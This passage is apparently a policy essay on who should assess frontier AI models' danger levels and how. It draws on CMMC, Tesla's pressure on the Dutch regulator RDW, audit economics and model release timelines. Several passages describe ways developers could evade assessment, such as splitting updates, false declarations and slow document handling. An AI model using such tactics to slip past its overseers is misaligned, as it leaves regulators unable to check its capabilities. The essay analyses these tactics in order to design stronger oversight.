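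Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) covers a survey in which contractors' average self-reported score rose from 33 in 2025 to 51, while their confidence in the accuracy of their scores fell by 24 percentage points. CyberSheath, a cybersecurity vendor that benefits if contractors worry about compliance, commissioned the survey. It didn't recheck anyone's score, so it can't show whether security improved or companies scored themselves more generously.

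### Tesla and the Dutch vehicle authority

A government assessor can also depend on the party it rates. Tesla needed approval to offer Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system, in Europe, and applied to the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW. RDW had to decide whether to allow the system rather than which level it had, but the relationship between company and assessor is much the same.

On October 7, 2026, Reuters published an investigation based on hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and regulators in seven countries. Claims Journal's reprint, *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), reports that Tesla repeatedly tried to make the Dutch review less intensive. In November 2024, a Tesla employee told the Dutch regulator, RDW, that the company's leaders would "measure the goodwill" of the authority by whether vehicle tests began that month. Lambert (2026),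 in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, gives further details from the same emails.

European rules make carmakers pay for these reviews. In April 2025, Tesla objected to a €365,000 bill for five months of RDW's work. It said it would withhold payment until it received an hour-by-hour account for every RDW employee on the project, and it didn't want to pay for five of them to visit its factory near Berlin. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority "might adjust or reduce the required effort moving forward".

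Tesla also wanted RDW to accept the company's own test reports instead of sending an inspector, and RDW offered to watch some tests remotely. When Tesla resisted a meeting about its software updates, an RDW employee replied that RDW didn't want to go too deeply into technical details. RDW also agreed to tell Tesla in advance about planned tests and the names of the safety drivers, according to Schröder's *Tesla FSD in Europa* (2026).

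RDW approved the system in April 2026, at first only for the Netherlands. By October, eight EU countries allowed it, and RDW was asking the rest of the EU to do the same. A vote could come as early as December. Other regulators were relying heavily on the Dutch work, so any weakness in it could affect decisions in other countries.

RDW denies that Tesla influenced the result. It told Reuters that it assesses all manufacturers' systems "objectively and independently" and that contact with manufacturers is a routine part of the job. RDW says it examined the system for more than a year and a half, on its test track and on public roads. When Tesla fans pressed it in November 2025, it told them that their messages would have "no influence" on its decision (CleanTechnica, 2025). In June 2026, after questions about the safety statistics that Tesla had sent to regulators, RDW said the company hadn't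 misled it (NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026)).

The emails don't prove that RDW approved an unsafe system or skipped a necessary test. An authority can reasonably watch a test by video or look for savings after a complaint about cost. Norway's road authority also saw data from RDW's assessment and found it less flattering to the system than Tesla's own statistics, which is some evidence of independence. But RDW asked Tesla for ideas on reducing the work while the company was refusing to pay for it, and a company that disputes its bill doesn't normally get to help redesign its own inspection. Five experts on autonomous-vehicle regulation who read the exchanges for Reuters were concerned about RDW's impartiality.

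Tesla could also influence RDW by withholding information. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that Tesla said that same April it couldn't provide more information until the regulator clarified how it would keep a particular document secret. A government body that tests AI models by voluntary agreement is in a weaker position than RDW, because Tesla at least needed RDW's approval.

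### How much of this applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in other industries, although they believe the same conflict of interest exists wherever outsiders audit for a fee. They found that the same firm reports differently when its client neither chooses nor pays it. This finding is the most likely to carry over to AI, but there is no good reason to expect an 80% fall in false ratings of AI models.

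A Gujarat auditor measured known substances against a numerical limit, and another team could repeat the measurements with the same methods. Two honest teams can disagree about whether an AI model has crossed a danger threshold because they interpret the definition differently, and changing how they are paid won't resolve that. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. Frontier AI has few assessment companies and few developers, so each assessor has more to lose from upsetting a single developer.

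**Pooled fees.** Developers could pay a levy to a regulator, which would pay assessors a flat fee that covered the work. The regulator should collect the money before the assessment starts, so a developer can't withhold payment as Tesla did. In 2008, New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to accept a related rule requiring payment upfront. A pool with few members wouldn't remove all the pressure, though. If one developer supplied 40% of the money, its complaints about cost would be hard to ignore.

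A regulator could assign each developer an assessor, drawn by lot from those with the right skills and no conflict of interest. This would change the FRONTIER Act's arrangement, under which developers hire their own verification organizations. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which seems right for frontier AI. The assessor would also need a legal right to enter, or a developer could refuse anyone it considered too strict.

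Rotation looks weaker. It can keep an assessor from getting too close to one company, but Gujarat's experience suggests it won't stop a developer from choosing one lenient assessor after another. With only a few qualified assessors, it could also force out the one who knows the developer's systems best.

**Repeat tests** look more promising, partly because an AI developer can preserve the exact version of a model that the first team tested, whereas a factory's pollution changes from day to day. But checking a random 20% of results would not be enough. In Gujarat, an auditor who faked ten readings had roughly an 89% chance that at least one would face a repeat, since 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.89. An AI assessor might need to skew only the finding that a model is just below a threshold, and would have an 80% chance of escaping a check. A second team should therefore repeat the tests behind every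 finding that lets a developer avoid major safeguards.

I would be more cautious about accuracy pay. A bonus for agreeing with the second team makes sense when a test has clear right answers, but on matters of judgment it would reward assessors for guessing what their colleagues will say.

**Published dissent.** An assessor could publish its own level next to the developer's and give the main reason for any difference, leaving out details that would help an attacker. This would take little extra work, and it would let outsiders see when a developer had rejected unwelcome advice. Outsiders have much less information in the Dutch case. RDW called Tesla's system "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April 2026 and "at least as safe" in June, but released no data to support either statement. RDW cites Tesla's trade secrets and says it makes its own decisions about what to withhold.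 Oliver Carsten, a transport safety professor at the University of Leeds, told Reuters he saw no reason why details of the testing and the system's performance couldn't be public. For AI, the law should settle before testing starts what an assessor will publish, so that a developer can't use access to bargain over it.

The threat of a lawsuit gives an assessor a reason to be careful only if someone is likely to discover a bad rating. Gujarat's auditors already risked losing their certification, but many still filed false reports because the board barely checked them. If an assessor misrates a dangerous AI model, the discovery might come after a catastrophe whose damages no small assessor could pay. Liability would work better for statements that a regulator could prove false early, such as a report of a test that never took place.

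## Can the assessor keep pace, and should the stakes decide who assesses?

An assessor with full access and no ties to the developer can still finish too late. If the developer releases a new model every month or two, a careful rating may arrive after the decision it was supposed to inform.

### How long a level takes and how long it lasts

A J3016 declaration is the quickest way to assign a level, since it adds almost no time or cost to the design work. The level lasts until the manufacturer changes the feature's role, which it could do overnight with a software update.

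A technology readiness assessment has no fixed length, but it probably takes months, even without new tests, because it requires finding experts and satisfying several officials. The resulting TRL has no expiry date and remains valid for the same design in the same conditions, but a redesigned part or a harsher environment calls for a new assessment.

In a CMMI appraisal, the lead appraiser accepts a sample at least 30 days before the examination, the team may spend five days on site, and the CMMI Institute normally takes up to 30 days to review the result. That comes to about 65 days, not counting the company's own preparation.

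| Method | Time | Main cost | How long the result lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| J3016 declaration | Almost none beyond the design work | The manufacturer's own staff | Until the feature's role changes |
| Technology readiness assessment | Probably months | Three to five experts, plus any new tests | Until the design or intended use changes |
| CMMI benchmark appraisal | About 65 days | At least four people, often for a week on site | 3 years |

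Whether these times are too long depends on the life of the thing being rated. Sixty-five days is about 6% of the three years for which a CMMI rating is valid, but it would be most or all of the time that some AI models spend as their developer's newest.

### One developer's year

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, 28 to 58 days later. Even with full access, OpenAI had needed 25 days, from August 7 to September 1, to determine whether GPT-6 Astra was Critical. Any outside testers who joined after the August 7 announcement had at most 27 days before that model's release. Executive Order 14409 gives the US government up to 30 days with each model it covers.

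If OpenAI kept up its planned pace for a year, an assessor would face roughly this much work:

| | A release every 58 days | A release every 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Models in a year | 6 | 13 |
| Work at 25 days per model | 150 days | 325 days |
| Work at 65 days per model | 390 days | 845 days |
| Models between six-monthly reports | About 3 | About 6 |

A team as fast as OpenAI's could just about keep up, although at the quicker pace it would have almost no break between assessments. On the CMMI timetable, the work would need two or three teams, and a team that started on a model's release day would finish after the next model was out. Its results would still have some value because customers often keep using older models. The last row shows how many models could come out between the reports that the FRONTIER Act would require from licensed auditors.

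This is a rough estimate from one release and one plan, and OpenAI dropped the plan. Developers can also slow down deliberately. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading "within days or weeks". They would have auditors examine matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, in depth at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a narrower review, and automated monitoring would run in between. This division seems sensible, because an assessor who already knows a company's security and testing methods shouldn't have to start from nothing with each model. The 65-day examination could cover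 the company, with a much shorter one for each model.

### Three kinds of assessor on one ladder

Another way to save time is to reserve the slowest assessments for cases where a mistake would do the most harm. The Pentagon designed its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) this way. It has three levels, and the level a contractor needs depends on the sensitivity of the information it handles.

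| CMMC level | What the contractor handles | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information | The contractor | Every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | The contractor or an authorized private firm | Every 3 years |
| 3 | Sensitive information that the most capable attackers are likely to target | Government assessors | Every 3 years |

The office buying the product or service writes the required level into the contract. At Level 2 it also specifies the type of assessor. Companies handling information in the government's defense categories, such as controlled technical data, generally need an assessment by a private firm, while those handling other sensitive information may assess themselves. A company that needs Level 3 must first pass a Level 2 assessment by a private firm. ISACA, which owns CMMI, also trains and certifies the individual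 assessors who work for these firms.

At every level, a senior company official must affirm each year that the company still meets the requirements. This affirmation matters most where nobody else checks. A company that knowingly makes a false affirmation to win or keep a contract can be liable under the False Claims Act for three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, which can cover an executive who signs without checking. A law firm's blog, Byte Back (2026), warned that a contractor's self-assessed score could become "Exhibit A" in such a case.

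The rollout began with self-assessments in November 2025 and was due to finish in November 2028, but the July 2026 suspension stopped it before the private assessments became compulsory. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, kept the self-assessments and promised "select government-led assessments" in the meantime (*Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). Officials also told contracting staff to remove the private Level 2 and government Level 3 assessments from contracts. The ladder still has three levels, but for now the upper two mostly lack the assessors who were supposed to make them more trustworthy.

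One reason was a shortage of assessors. In the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said there weren't enough to do the work by November. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) put the number at around 100 and cited experts who thought the program needed thousands. ISACA says the program affects more than 200,000 organizations. If a quarter of them needed a private assessment every three years, 100 firms would have to do about 16,700 a year, more than three a week each.

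The other main reason was cost, and the evidence on that is harder to interpret. The Small Business Administration estimated that certification could cost a small firm about $593,800, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm. The department's own estimate for a single assessment was at most $117,768. The larger figure may include security work that contractors already had to do, whoever assessed them. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* describes internal summaries of 997 responses to the department's request for comments, in which contractors often blamed software licenses, specialized systems and paperwork, though some complained about assessment fees. Hive Systems sells CMMC services, so it has an interest in shifting the blame away from assessments, but its distinction is fair because canceling outside assessments doesn't reduce the cost of a secure computer system.

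SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half the respondents supported the suspension. Most respondents stood to gain or lose from it. In *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer who helped create the program, argued against loosening the standard. By late October, a task force had discussed restarting the private assessments for a narrower group of companies, but the department had approved nothing and set no new date.

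CMMC therefore offers better evidence about the design than about the results. The rule for choosing an assessor is clear, and a contractor can't choose the easier kind. But the middle group was far too large for the available assessors, so the department went back to relying on self-assessments, which it had created the program to check.

### The same arrangement for AI

In frontier AI, by contrast, only a few companies would need an assessor, but each would need one often and at short notice.

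In a similar arrangement for AI, developers would declare the level of models with little dangerous ability, and a named executive would sign the declaration. For models in the middle, independent reviewers would examine the developer's reasoning. A government body would confirm the level of any model that triggered restrictions on its training, release or use.

Two real cases suggest how this might work. A middle-group reviewer could have examined Anthropic's partly subjective judgment that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research. The government would have assessed OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI had already restricted its work on the model, so a slower confirmation would have delayed the company without exposing the public to an unrestricted model. Assessors can take more time to be careful whenever the restrictions come first.

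Under this arrangement, though, the government would mostly confirm the declarations that least need checking. The top group should therefore include models that might be just below a threshold, and the government should have to agree before a developer treats one of them as safe.

Governments could probably handle that many cases. If four developers each had three models a year in the top group, there would be 12 to test. The UK AI Security Institute tested more than 30 models in its first two years or so, about 15 a year, though many of these 12 tests would have to be more thorough than its usual ones. At 25 days each, they would take 300 days of work, which two or three teams could share. The US center would need more than its $10 million a year to do the same.

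### Deciding which group a model belongs to

The hardest part is having to put the model in a group before anyone has assessed it. In CMMC, the buyer knows what information it is about to hand over, but with an AI model the stakes depend on what the model can do, which the assessment is supposed to find out.

A computing threshold like the EU's is a partial answer, because a developer can apply it before training starts. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing for models above such a threshold in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A threshold works well for deciding who must get an outside assessment, but less well for separating the middle group from the top one, because two models trained with the same computing power can differ a good deal at hacking.

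The developer's previous model may be a better starting point for that boundary. If that model ended up in the top group, the next one would start there, and the developer would have to show why it belonged lower. Quick screening tests could also move a model up. OpenAI's first warning about Astra took only a few days, so screening can take less time than a full assessment.

Random checks would discourage false declarations in the lowest group, but only if the penalty is large. If a developer declares 13 models in a year and the government picks three at random to test, each false declaration has about a 23% chance of being tested. If the developer saves $10 million by avoiding a review, the penalty must be more than about $43 million for the expected penalty to exceed the saving, even if the test always detects the lie. A fine of three times the saving wouldn't be enough. The government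 could test more models, raise the fine or hold the executive who signed personally responsible. With so few models, testing more of them seems easiest.

A model's group also has to change when the model does, so CMMC's three-year interval would make little sense here. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those stop being true. A rating could cover one version of a model with particular tools and a particular limit on reasoning effort. More training, new tools, a higher limit or a serious incident would then trigger a new screening.

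Not every change should lead to a full assessment, or the assessors would fall behind again. But if only large updates trigger one, a developer could avoid it by splitting a large update into five small ones. The simplest remedy is to compare each new version with the last one an assessor rated, not with the version just before it. Small changes would then add up until they triggered an assessment.

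### The 60 to 90 day wait

In November 2026, Amodei proposed requiring developers to wait before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. The wait would last "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), and a government agency could extend it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself.

The proposal mainly aims to slow AI progress, and forecasts suggest it would do so only modestly. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the full wait would delay AI able to automate all AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that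 a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delays are this short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

The two analyses use the same model of AI progress, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large and assumes, generously, that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Even so, 126 days is well short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide.

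The wait looks more useful as time for an assessor to work. Ninety days would cover a 25-day assessment like OpenAI's and a repeat by a second team, with some time left to argue about the result. Sixty days would be tight, and fourteen would not have been enough for OpenAI to settle Astra's level, even with its own staff and full access. Lifland still thinks the shorter wait is worthwhile, partly because it lets Anthropic practice.

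However, the wait would cover only the use of a model to improve later models. A developer could still sell the model to the public on the first day, so the wait would not help an assessor worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons unless a separate rule delayed the release. The wait also applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", which again raises the question of who decides which models qualify. A developer that wanted to avoid the wait could describe a large improvement as a small one.

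A fixed number of days also gives the developer a reason to be slow with documents, since the wait would end whether or not the assessor had finished. The agency's power to extend the wait would help, particularly if the days were counted only from when the assessor had the model and the records. The law should limit the length of each extension and make the agency explain it publicly, because the developer needs some protection from an assessor that never finishes.
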